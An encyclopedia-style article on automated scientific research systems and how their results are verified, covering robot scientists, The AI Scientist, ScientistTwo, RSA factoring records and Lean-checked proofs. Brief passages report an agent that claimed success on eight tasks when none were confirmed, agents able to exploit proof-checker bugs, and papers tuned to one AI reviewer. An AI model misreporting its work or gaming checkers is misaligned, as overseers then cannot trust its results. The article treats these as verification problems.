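# Automated scientific research systems and how their results and efficiency are verified

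## What automated research systems are and how their results can be checked

An automated research system is an AI system that carries out at least one stage of scientific research and chooses its own next step within that stage. Some control laboratory robots. Most recent ones are agents, which are language models that act in repeated steps and use tools such as a code runner or a web search. Different systems have matched yeast genes to enzymes, picked out candidate drugs, improved mathematical bounds and written whole papers. Verifying a claim means checking that it is true using evidence other than the claimant's word, and how far this is possible varies greatly between systems.

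The requirement that the system choose the next step excludes a lot of ordinary AI use. A scientist who asks a chatbot one question and then decides alone what to do with the answer is using a tool. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey that deals mainly with computing research, applies nearly the same test, requiring that the system, rather than a human, select the next action. It divides research into ten stages that a system may take over: forming ideas, reviewing literature, generating hypotheses, designing experiments, coding, running experiments, analysing data, writing, reviewing, and closed-loop iteration, in which the results of one round determine the next.

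Ding and colleagues grade autonomy from L0 to L5. At L0 and L1, the system is a tool that may search or write code while a person directs the work. An L2 system works like an assistant, completing one bounded stage and handing the result to a scientist. L3 systems run the whole process from idea to report, and L4 systems also feed results back into the next step. L5, open-ended research, is an aspiration, and the survey assigns no existing system to it. The boundaries between levels are unclear, and when a second reader graded ten of the works from their abstracts, the two readers agreed on the level only half the time. The grades also don't measure whether results have been independently checked, so a system can write a full report at L3 without anyone independent having decided whether its findings are new or true.

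### From robot scientists to language model agents

Automated scientific research is older than language models. DENDRAL, a 1960s program, searched for chemical structures that would explain mass spectrometer readings. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) call it the first application of AI to a problem of scientific reasoning in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*. Later programs such as BACON took data that people typed in and inferred laws in the form of equations. Most of these programs ran no experiments of their own and did not feed results back into their models.

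The robot Adam both formed hypotheses and tested them. Sparkes and colleagues commissioned it at the end of 2005 to study "locally orphan" enzymes, which biologists know yeast contains but whose genes they have not identified. For each enzyme, Adam's software looked up the genes that encode it in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. It treated each match as a hypothesis about which gene encodes the enzyme. Adam then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict which nutrients would alter the growth of a yeast strain lacking that gene. Robot arms set up as many as 1,000 experiments a day, in which the strain grew next to normal yeast, with and without the nutrients. Plate readers recorded the growth, and a statistical analysis confirmed or refuted the hypothesis.

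Adam's makers first reported in 2009 that it had produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. They repeated the experiments for three of those 12 by hand and found support in the literature for six more. The other three rested only on Adam's own measurements.

Eve, the successor, applied the method to drug discovery. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues engineered yeast strains that depend on an enzyme from a parasite, such as the one that causes malaria, and grew them beside a strain that depends on the human version of the enzyme (*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, 2015). A promising compound stops the growth of strains with the parasite enzyme but not the strain with the human one. Eve's software uses a first batch of results to fit a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its structure, then picks the next compounds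 to test and refits the formula. People defined the problem and engineered the tests beforehand, and Williams and colleagues write that this "was the extent of human intellectual effort".

Two related fields, automated machine learning and self-driving laboratories, developed alongside these systems. Automated machine learning uses programs to design learning programs. Auto-WEKA (2013) searched jointly over learning algorithms and their settings, and from 2017 neural architecture search automated the search for neural network layouts. In self-driving laboratories, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. In 2020, one such system, a mobile robot, searched for better photocatalysts by varying ten quantities at once.

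People fixed the goal of each of these systems in advance, and the goal determined how to check the result. They could measure whether the yeast grew or how well the network predicted the test data. The search space, the set of all candidate solutions a method can consider, was narrow enough for one test to work on every candidate. Language model agents have less fixed goals, and Ding and colleagues write that the capability transferred to them but the verification did not. The AI Scientist (2024), for instance, starts from a topic and a code template and returns a finished paper. It partly chooses its own question, and nobody can build a test for the answer before knowing the question.

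Their count gives this limited support. Of the 24 systems they examined, nine closed the loop from result to next step. In seven of these, an internal score or an automated reviewer triggered the next round. The developers of another asserted a loop without showing how it worked. Only CAMEO, a 2020 materials platform that predates language model agents, used a physical measurement to choose the next experiment. The sample is small and leans towards computing, where laboratory checks are rare, so it cannot show how common loops driven by physical measurements are in self-driving laboratories. Some language model systems, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, did keep the older arrangement. In both, a model proposes programs and an evaluator program selects among them by automatically scoring each one.

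### Hard to find, easy to check

Evaluators work best on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and factoring is the standard example. The RSA cryptosystem, which protects much internet traffic, builds a public key by multiplying two large secret primes. Anyone who recovers the primes can break the key. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of such numbers and challenged people to factor them.

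On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to factor RSA-896, a number with 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits. Weis (2026) printed the two 135-digit factors in *RSA-896*, so anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them, without trusting Weis or Claude. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those endings is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. A computer does the full multiplication in far less than a second.

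Finding the factors is much harder. There are roughly 3 × 10^132 primes with 135 digits, far too many to try. The established method, the general number field sieve, avoids trying them one by one but still needs an enormous amount of computing. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the run took ten days and used about 30 GPU-years, the work 30 GPUs would do in a year.

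Multiplying two factors together confirms that they are correct, but not how long the search took or whether somebody leaked them. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) counted two records in 16 days, the earlier being the 260-digit RSA-260, which Eric Lu factored. Anyone could confirm Lu's factor, but he gave almost no details of how he found it beyond a remark about "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American supposed that he had sampled primes at random and divided until one fitted, but there are more than 10^127 primes of the right length, which rules that out. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, attributes the result to the number field sieve running on GPUs.

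*Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes an engineer using Claude to coordinate computing capacity for the RSA-896 search, with no new algorithm. *Is RSA broken?* likewise attributes the year's records to faster engineering. The computing time for RSA-896 is hard to interpret by itself. The 240-digit RSA-240 took the equivalent of about 1,000 years on a single processor core, but that number is smaller and was factored on a different kind of chip. RSA-896 is also only one instance of the general factoring problem, so factoring it shows little about how well a method will work on others.

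In November 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, had found a way to factor 1024-bit keys with fewer resources. This is a different sort of claim because it concerns the resources needed for factoring, so multiplication can't confirm it. A checker has to work out what resources the new method needs and compare them with those of a baseline, the established method it is supposed to beat.

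In most fields, checking a result is harder than multiplying numbers. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, note that systems in mathematics and program search can generate and score huge numbers of candidates because verifying each one takes very little computation, and that this approach has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. Producing a thousand hypotheses overnight helps little if the laboratory can test only ten of them in a month.

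### The kinds of check, from strongest to weakest

Ding and colleagues rank checks on eight levels, based on whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. The version below is shorter and changes the order in one place.

1. Formal proof. A small program, such as the core of the proof language Lean, checks every logical step. If it accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, and no eloquence can sway it. The program cannot tell whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, so a person still has to read the statement.

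2. Running code. A test executes the program and compares the output with the right answer. A pass settles the matter for the inputs that the test covers and leaves all other inputs open.

3. Physical experiment. Nature supplies the answer, and the system cannot talk its way past a measurement. The interpretation can still be wrong. One of Adam's hypotheses held that the yeast gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and experiments involving 11 nutrients agreed. The gene turned out to encode part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast contained no regulation of that kind, so its software could not consider the alternative. (The gene may do both jobs; Sparkes and colleagues mention some evidence for that.)

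4. Statistical test on unseen data. The system forms its claim on one part of the data, and the checker tests the claim on a part held back. Ding and colleagues place this beside running code, above physical experiment, because it is automatic and objective. For claims about nature a lower place seems right. A new experiment can change a cause and record the effect, while held-back data usually share whatever flaws the original collection had, and a system that tries enough ideas will pass some tests by luck.

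5. Human judgement. Experts notice things that no test anticipates, but a fluent write-up can mislead them, and they often see only the surface. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guided a coding agent while looking at nothing but its output. The agent never completed a full task, because the faults lay in code that its guides could not see.

6. Another model's opinion. A model that grades a model tends to share its training data and its blind spots. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 in the role of evaluator could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. A model's report on its own work is weaker still: in one audit that Ding and colleagues cite, an agent claimed success on eight tasks out of eight, and verification confirmed none.

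The full ranking of checks also includes cited sources, learned scoring models and agreement among several agents, all ranked below physical experiment. A single result often needs more than one kind of check. For example, a drug candidate may come with code that runs correctly and an assay that gives a clear reading, but also with a paper that overstates what both show.

### True, efficient, faster

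All six kinds of check test whether a result is true, not whether the search that produced it was efficient or whether research as a whole went faster. People often mistake an answer to one of these three questions for an answer to the others. Eve is a useful case for separating them because Williams and colleagues supplied evidence on each.

The main finding was that TNP-470, a compound already under study as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme that the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* needs. The researchers confirmed this outside Eve's yeast system by testing the compound directly on the enzymes. Halving the activity of the parasite's enzyme took a concentration of 0.16 micromolar, while the human enzyme required more than 165 micromolar, about a thousand times as much. This is good evidence that TNP-470 blocks the parasite's enzyme, but it does not show that the compound would cure malaria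 in people.

The TNP-470 finding is no evidence that Eve searches well, because the drug-repositioning work that produced it did not use the learning part of the system, which picks promising compounds. Eve tested a library of about 1,600 existing drugs one after another and then retested the hits. To assess the learning part, Williams and colleagues ran a simulation on the recorded results for a different library, of about 14,400 compounds. They counted the money saved on skipped compounds as a benefit, and missed hits and each cycle of learning as costs. In the example they present, testing between a third and a half of the library was cheapest. The baseline was testing every compound in a random order. They acknowledge that sorting the compounds by chemical diversity would probably have found hits sooner, but they did not try it, so part of the method's advantage may come from a weak baseline.

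Williams and colleagues say that developing a new drug takes more than ten years and costs more than a billion dollars. They concede that discovery, the part Eve automates, costs little compared with the later stages, but they argue that late failures are intrinsically hard to prevent, whereas full automation could soon cut the cost of discovery radically. They may well be right. But if discovery takes, say, a tenth of the total time, a machine that did it instantly would shorten development by only a tenth, unless it also sent better candidates into the trials.

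## How a system goes from an idea to a finished paper

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist with university researchers in Canada and Britain and released a first version in 2024. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the full design. The system works only on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers. It sends prompts to existing language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, runs the code they return and feeds the results into the next prompt.

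The older of the system's two versions starts from a code template, a small working experiment that a person writes for each topic, while the newer one writes its own starting code. Both go through four phases: ideas, experiments, write-up and review.

### From a topic to a list of ideas

The user names a research area, and a language model proposes ideas, which the system stores in an archive. In further rounds, the model adds variations and extensions of the archived ideas. Each entry has a title, a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. In the older version, the model also scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.

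The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers, to check whether its ideas are new. The older version makes up to ten rounds of queries, refining its search as results come in, and discards ideas that look too much like published work. The remaining ideas go on to the experiments.

The system can keep an idea that isn't new if earlier researchers described it in different words or the search misses their paper. A search for similar papers also doesn't show whether an idea is worth pursuing, and the model's scores for its own proposals are weak evidence of that.

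### A tree search over code

In the older version, a coding assistant edits the template to run up to five experiments in a row, and tries up to four times to fix each one that crashes. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Scientist-v2* that running experiments one after another in this way often led to short-sighted research. The newer version therefore keeps many variants of an experiment and chooses which to develop.

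The variants form a tree. Each node is one experiment script with its plan, results, plots and error messages. To make a node, Claude writes a plan and the code for it, and the system runs the code for at most an hour. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. Otherwise, it plots the results, and a model that can read images checks the plots for faults such as missing legends or nonsensical axes. A node with faulty plots also counts as buggy.

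The system then extends several nodes at once. With a preset probability, it tries to repair a buggy node. Otherwise, GPT-4o picks the most promising working node based on its scores, training progress and plots, and Claude writes an improved version.

This search runs four times, once for each stage of the research:

1. Preliminary investigation produces a basic prototype and ends when the prototype runs.

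2. Tuning adjusts settings such as the learning rate. It ends when training is stable and the code has run on at least two datasets.

3. The research agenda covers the main experiments and lasts until the computing budget runs out.

4. Ablation removes or changes parts of the method to find out what each one contributes. It also lasts until the budget runs out.

After each stage, a language model compares the nodes at the ends of the branches and picks the best one as the root of the next tree. One run studied how to stop image classifiers from relying on shortcuts. The experiment in the first node used handwritten digits, coloured so that a classifier could rely on colour instead of shape, and tested whether slower learning in certain weights would prevent this. Later nodes fixed a crash, tuned the strength of the slowdown and added two sets of photographs. The ablations then varied details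 such as the length of the warm-up period.

This procedure is good at getting code to run, but a script can finish without errors, produce tidy plots and still test something other than the hypothesis. Because each stage grows from a single node, a fault in that node can pass into everything that follows. The system repeats its best experiments with different random starting points, which guards against lucky results but not against faulty code. Some faults even make a node look more promising. For example, scores go up if test examples leak into the training data. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, list such leakage among the pitfalls of these systems, along with a poor choice of benchmark, the standard test used to compare methods.

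Other systems have also failed at the experiment stage. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) ran four attempts at a paper through a chain of six agents, and three failed during implementation or evaluation. One recurring fault was that the code departed from the plan as the agents tried to get something running.

### Write-up and automated review

In the writing phase, the system turns the notes, results and plots into a PDF. A language model fills in a blank conference template section by section. It searches Semantic Scholar for related work, in up to 20 rounds, and writes a reason for each citation. An image-reading model compares the figures with their captions. In the newer version, the whole process from idea to PDF takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. Any mistake in the notes carries over into the paper, and the writing model can add others, such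 as an inaccurate citation or a misread graph.

Finally, the Automated Reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the PDF and writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The model is then prompted to act as the conference official who weighs the reviews, and it returns scores and a decision to accept or reject. By Lu and colleagues' measures, these decisions match those of human reviewers about as well as human reviewers match each other. But the system reads only the PDF, so it can detect a fault in the code only if the fault shows in the text or figures.

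### The workshop test

The team submitted three of the papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading conference, to see how human reviewers would judge them. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, collects negative and unexpected results in deep learning. Its organisers and the conference leadership agreed to the test beforehand, and the team promised to withdraw any accepted paper. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones.

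People chose what to submit but did not edit the code, results or text. Yamada and colleagues write that the system first produced about twenty ideas on the workshop's theme, then about twenty more after the team changed the prompt to ask for real-world applications. The team picked three of these ideas, ran the system several times on each and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Lu and colleagues write that they selected for fit with the workshop, code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and proper formatting.

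One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The successful paper reported a negative result. It tested whether a neural network would cope better with new combinations of familiar parts if training penalised large jumps in its representation from one symbol to the next. On arithmetic expressions, the penalty did not improve accuracy much and sometimes hindered learning. The finding suited this workshop, but might have been less welcome at a venue focused mainly on improvements.

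One of the three papers was accepted, by a workshop that took 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. The workshop's acceptance rate supports her view. If each of three papers has a 70% chance, at least one gets in 97% of the time, and the average is about two. One or none gets in 22% of the time, so a single acceptance is a little below average but could easily be due to chance. The team judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference. They also note that the test was meant to find out whether the system could get any paper accepted, not how often it would.

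### What the reviewers missed

Two of the three reviewers let the team publish their reviews. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 wrote that the method penalised changes in the network's hidden state, its running memory of the expression so far. The code instead applied the penalty to the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol before the network processes it. Yamada and colleagues had noted in their own inspection of the paper and code that the paper's wording could easily lead readers to make this mistake. The other reviewer gave a 6 with low confidence, choosing the option for reviewers who have quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

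The most serious problem was that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The paper was about handling new combinations, but a network can answer many repeated ones from memory, so the overlap could have hidden a real benefit of the method. This makes the negative result hard to trust. Neither published review mentions the overlap, which Yamada and colleagues found by examining the code. They also found that one figure showed one type of network clearly outperforming another, although the text ranked the second at least as high. They still considered the paper technically sound and a borderline acceptance for a workshop.

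Peer review showed that the system could write a paper that specialists considered a reasonable workshop contribution, which was new in 2025. It did not show that the finding was true, because reviewers judge a paper mostly by its text and rarely run the code. The same applies to papers by people, but a human author has usually spent weeks with the experiment and may notice that something is wrong, whereas here nobody had to understand the work before it was submitted.

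Acceptance also means different things at different venues. Trehan and Chopra's one completed paper was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author. Google researchers later had two AI reviewers judge four papers from that conference by the standards of the main conferences, and both reviewers rejected all four.

### Known failures and the case for progress

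Lu and colleagues list common failures: naive or underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, a lack of methodological depth, errors in running the experiments, duplicated figures, and hallucinations such as inaccurate citations. They add that it is unclear whether AI systems can make the great conceptual leaps of science, and that overconfident errors have been hard to eliminate.

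The researchers still expect rapid improvement. When they ran The AI Scientist on models released between 2023 and 2025, papers from newer models received higher scores from the Automated Reviewer, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Scores also rose as the tree search budget increased from 5 nodes to 30. The researchers also cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. Sakana AI calls the link between better models and better papers a "scaling law" and predicts that future versions will be substantially more capable.

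The prediction is plausible, but all the scores behind it came from the Automated Reviewer, which receives only the PDF. Newer models write more fluently, so a higher score could reflect better prose as well as better science. The 57% overlap would not have lowered a score unless the paper mentioned it. Even on this measure, papers from the best models in the study only approached the borderline for workshop acceptance.

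### ScientistTwo

Later systems tie the writing more closely to the experiments. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) describes a Google system that starts from a published method and tries to beat it. The system ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, both much newer than the models used for the workshop paper. Nam and colleagues report that it improved on the human method for 86 of 107 problems, by 25.2% on average.

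ScientistTwo first lists the weaknesses of the published method and proposes ideas to fix them, ranked by novelty. The novelty check uses just two reference papers from a Google search. The system reproduces the published method on a small part of the benchmark and tries each idea there. A critic agent then discards the idea, approves it for the full benchmark or sends it back for adjustment. After each round, the system uses the successes and failures so far to propose a better idea, which it tests along with an untried one from the original list. It stops after four rounds or four successes, and writes no paper if nothing works.

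ScientistTwo runs ablations on its best idea and can change the method based on the results. On one problem, recognising images unlike those in a classifier's training data, it listed five weaknesses of the published method and proposed Procrustes-DS, with one component to address each. In the ablations, the component that gave the method its name, a way of aligning the network's layers, added 0.01%. Another lowered the score on the hardest dataset from 96.83% to 88.02%. The system removed or replaced all five components, and the final version, still called Procrustes-DS, beat the published method. The AI Scientist also runs ablations, but they are its last experimental stage, so it has no later stage for rebuilding the method.

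An AI reviewer, ScholarPeer, scores the draft. If the score is below 8 out of 10, another agent plans and runs experiments to answer the criticisms. This happens at most twice, and then a final agent can send the method itself back for one more revision.

### How the problems were chosen and what they cost

All 107 problems come from machine learning papers accepted at leading conferences, and the "human best" for each problem is the method in that one paper. Nam and colleagues took 43 of the problems, 38 from NeurIPS 2025 and five from ICLR 2026, from the test set of an earlier system. *AutoSOTA* (2026) describes that system, which improves published methods mostly by changing their settings. Its developers kept only papers with relevant methods, usable public code and affordable experiments. Nam and colleagues applied the same filter to the ICML 2026 spotlight papers, which gave the other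 64 problems.

This is a reasonable way to find problems that a machine can attempt, but it favors experiments that need few resources and produce clear numerical scores. AutoSOTA had already reported gains on all five ICLR papers, so those problems were known to have room for improvement. ScientistTwo succeeded on 37 of the 43 older problems (86%) and 49 of the 64 new ones (77%). The lower rate on the new problems may also reflect stronger papers, since spotlights are a conference's better submissions.

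An attempt took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average, including computing. That average covers 33 NeurIPS problems, the same number the system solved, so it probably leaves out failed attempts. At the same price, all 107 problems would have cost about $400,000. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that many academic laboratories may be unable to afford the system.

The average gain of 25.2% covers only the 86 successes. Their median gain is 7.7%, so a few very large gains pull the average up. If the 21 failures count as zero, the average falls to about 20%. The figures come from Gemini, which read the main results table of each paper ten times.

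The size of a percentage improvement also depends on the measure used. Procrustes-DS cut the average false positive rate from 3.76% to 2.17%, a relative improvement of 42%. On the same data, its score on another standard measure of the task rose from 99.30 to 99.56, an improvement of 0.3%. An average over many papers mixes both kinds of measures.

### Did the human methods get equal tuning?

ScientistTwo reproduces the published method but does not try to improve it. A new idea can get two rounds of adjustment on the small benchmark and two more on the full one, and it may be revised again after the ablations and the final review. The system also tries up to eight ideas and keeps the one with the best results on the full benchmark, which is a form of selection by test score. The original researchers presumably tuned their methods before publishing, but nobody measured how much. A fair test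 would give the published method the same rounds of adjustment as the new one.

AutoSOTA's median gain of 2.7% across 105 papers gives a rough idea of how much tuning can improve results. On the NeurIPS problems that both systems improved, the median gain was 3.7% for AutoSOTA and 7.0% for ScientistTwo. On four ICLR papers, AutoSOTA gained more, with 5.0% against 2.2%. Tuning could therefore account for a good part of a typical gain, but the two systems sometimes optimised different measures, so the difference between their gains does not isolate the value of the new ideas.

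ScientistTwo, the system by Nam and colleagues, partly guards against crediting a new idea with gains it didn't cause. On one ICLR problem, it found a variant that beat the published method on five of six measures, but its critic agent rejected the variant after tracing the gain to general training settings. Rejecting such variants is sensible, and The AI Scientist had no similar rule. Still, an ablation only shows how much worse the new method gets without one of its parts, not how much better the old method would get with equally careful tuning.

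### Reviews of ScientistTwo's papers

Most of the evidence on the quality of the papers comes from AI reviewers. ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of them, but the system had used ScholarPeer's criticisms to revise them. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in the system's development, accepted 72.1%. Its verdicts on the original papers allow a comparison:

| Source of the problems | Problems improved | Acceptance rate, original papers | Acceptance rate, ScientistTwo's papers |
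|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 33 of 38 | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| ICLR 2026 | 4 of 5 | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 49 of 64 | 96.9% | 69.4% |

By this measure, ScientistTwo's papers are about as good as ordinary NeurIPS papers and clearly worse than the spotlight papers. The ICLR row has too few papers to mean much. The comparison favours ScientistTwo a little, since it wrote papers only where it had succeeded.

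The revisions on the ICML problems show how a system can learn to meet one reviewer's standards without improving by another's. The first round of criticism and new experiments raised the Stanford reviewer's acceptance rate from 49.0% to 73.5%, so the papers had also improved by a different reviewer's standards. The second round raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 79.6% to 93.9%, while the Stanford reviewer's fell to 69.4%, a loss of two papers.

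Nine experienced human reviewers also compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with papers by people. They rated the two groups equal overall, but preferred ScientistTwo's experiments and, by a small margin, the methods in the human papers. This is better evidence than the AI reviews, although it comes from a small panel organised by the developers rather than a conference. Nam and colleagues themselves say the system mostly makes local refinements and does not yet consistently reach the level of spotlight papers.

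A paper can get good reviews and still overstate its results. Nam and colleagues present DynaSpec-RAG, a forecasting method, as a showcase of work that earns acceptance. According to its abstract, the method strictly eliminates cases in which the added data makes a forecast worse. But the results table includes such a case, on electricity data, where the error rose from 0.1120 to 0.1135. The paper acknowledges this exception in the body but not in the abstract. ScientistTwo checks the code behind the papers with a separate audit from its predecessor, Google Research's *Science One Framework*.

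## Computer-checked proofs

A reviewer who reads only a paper can miss a fault in the work behind it. In mathematics, a computer can check the argument itself if someone writes it out precisely enough. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes far too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use software. The most popular choice among them is Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says his main reason for using Lean is Mathlib, a shared library of formalised mathematics that new proofs can build on.

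### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. This one is complete:

```
theorem one_add_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof comes after it. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Because 1 + 1 and 2 are written differently, Lean has to use their definitions to check that they are equal. The natural numbers start with 0, and a function S gives the next number, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Lean then checks the statement as follows.

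1. By the definition of 1, the left side is S(0) + S(0).
2. The second rule of addition turns this into S(S(0) + 0).
3. The first rule turns S(0) + 0 into S(0), which leaves S(S(0)).
4. The right side, 2, is also S(S(0)). The two sides are now the same expression, and reflexivity applies.

If the statement were 1 + 1 = 3, the right side would unfold to S(S(S(0))), the two sides would not match, and Lean would reject the proof. (Lean has a faster built-in method for sums of particular numbers, but it gives the same answers.)

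In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final check of each proof. People seldom write every step themselves. They use tactics, which are programs that search for the steps, or have a language model write the whole file. The tactics and the language model don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

A proof can also rest on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean even has a placeholder, `sorry`, for proofs that someone means to finish later, and Abramov (2025) shows in *The Math Is Haunted* that it will close any goal at all. Lean records each such gap as an axiom, so it leaves a trace. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. Three are standard:

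- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` allows related objects to count as one, as 1/2 and 2/4 count as one fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one.

Any other name on the list means that the theorem depends on a further assumption. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 uses no axioms.

### Proofs from an untrusted source

A Lean file is a program, and compiling it can run commands on the reader's computer. Its writer could also change the notation so that a statement does not mean what it appears to mean. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit such features, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

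For these it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. It then checks that the solution's statement matches the challenge exactly, including every definition it uses, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Finally, it runs the proof through several kernels.

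Checking a proof with one kernel is not enough, because kernels can have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding them. Lean's developers published two accounts of kernel bugs in August 2026 alone. An agent that cannot prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead, though Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try this in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

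Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that the kernel cannot accept a false theorem. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean now ships with four extra kernels, two of them from independent developers, and a false theorem would have to get past all of them, so relying on Lean to check this proof is less circular than it sounds.

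### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. This function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Some of its zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2, which gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

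Alpöge published a four-page note rather than a paper, as Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. The proof itself was about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

Nobody could read all that in a day, but a person only had to read the statement, which is one line of Mathlib. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formula uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published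 this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to fit the proof.

Andrew Sutherland (2026) posted his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release. All the files compiled, and the proof used only the three standard axioms. The independent kernel nanoda accepted the proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it after just over three minutes on 64. The copies of con-leche and the related kernel con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche supported that kind of definition and accepted the proof.

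Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same outcome from the University of Waterloo's servers. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose proof they were checking, but the result does not depend on their word alone. They published their logs, and dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The release also proves four related theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function.

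Four days later, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A more readable edition has 300,000. Rubinstein ran comparator on the short edition. The statements matched, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted the proof.

### When the statement is wrong

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its statement is short and experts had vetted it. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives an example of how a statement can go wrong. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so Fermat's Last Theorem is false in Lean if it is stated as "aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3", because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this statement as well formed, but no proof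 of it will pass.

A mistake that makes a statement false therefore tends to be found. A mistake that makes the statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may be true and easier to prove.

Readers have trouble spotting such mistakes when the definitions are long. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the list of building blocks from which all finite groups are made. To know what the theorem means, a reader has to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions. Many of these describe the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. Xena gives Axiom's proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem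 would be false. The proof is therefore good evidence against omissions, but it doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it lets in extra groups, because a longer list makes the theorem weaker.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

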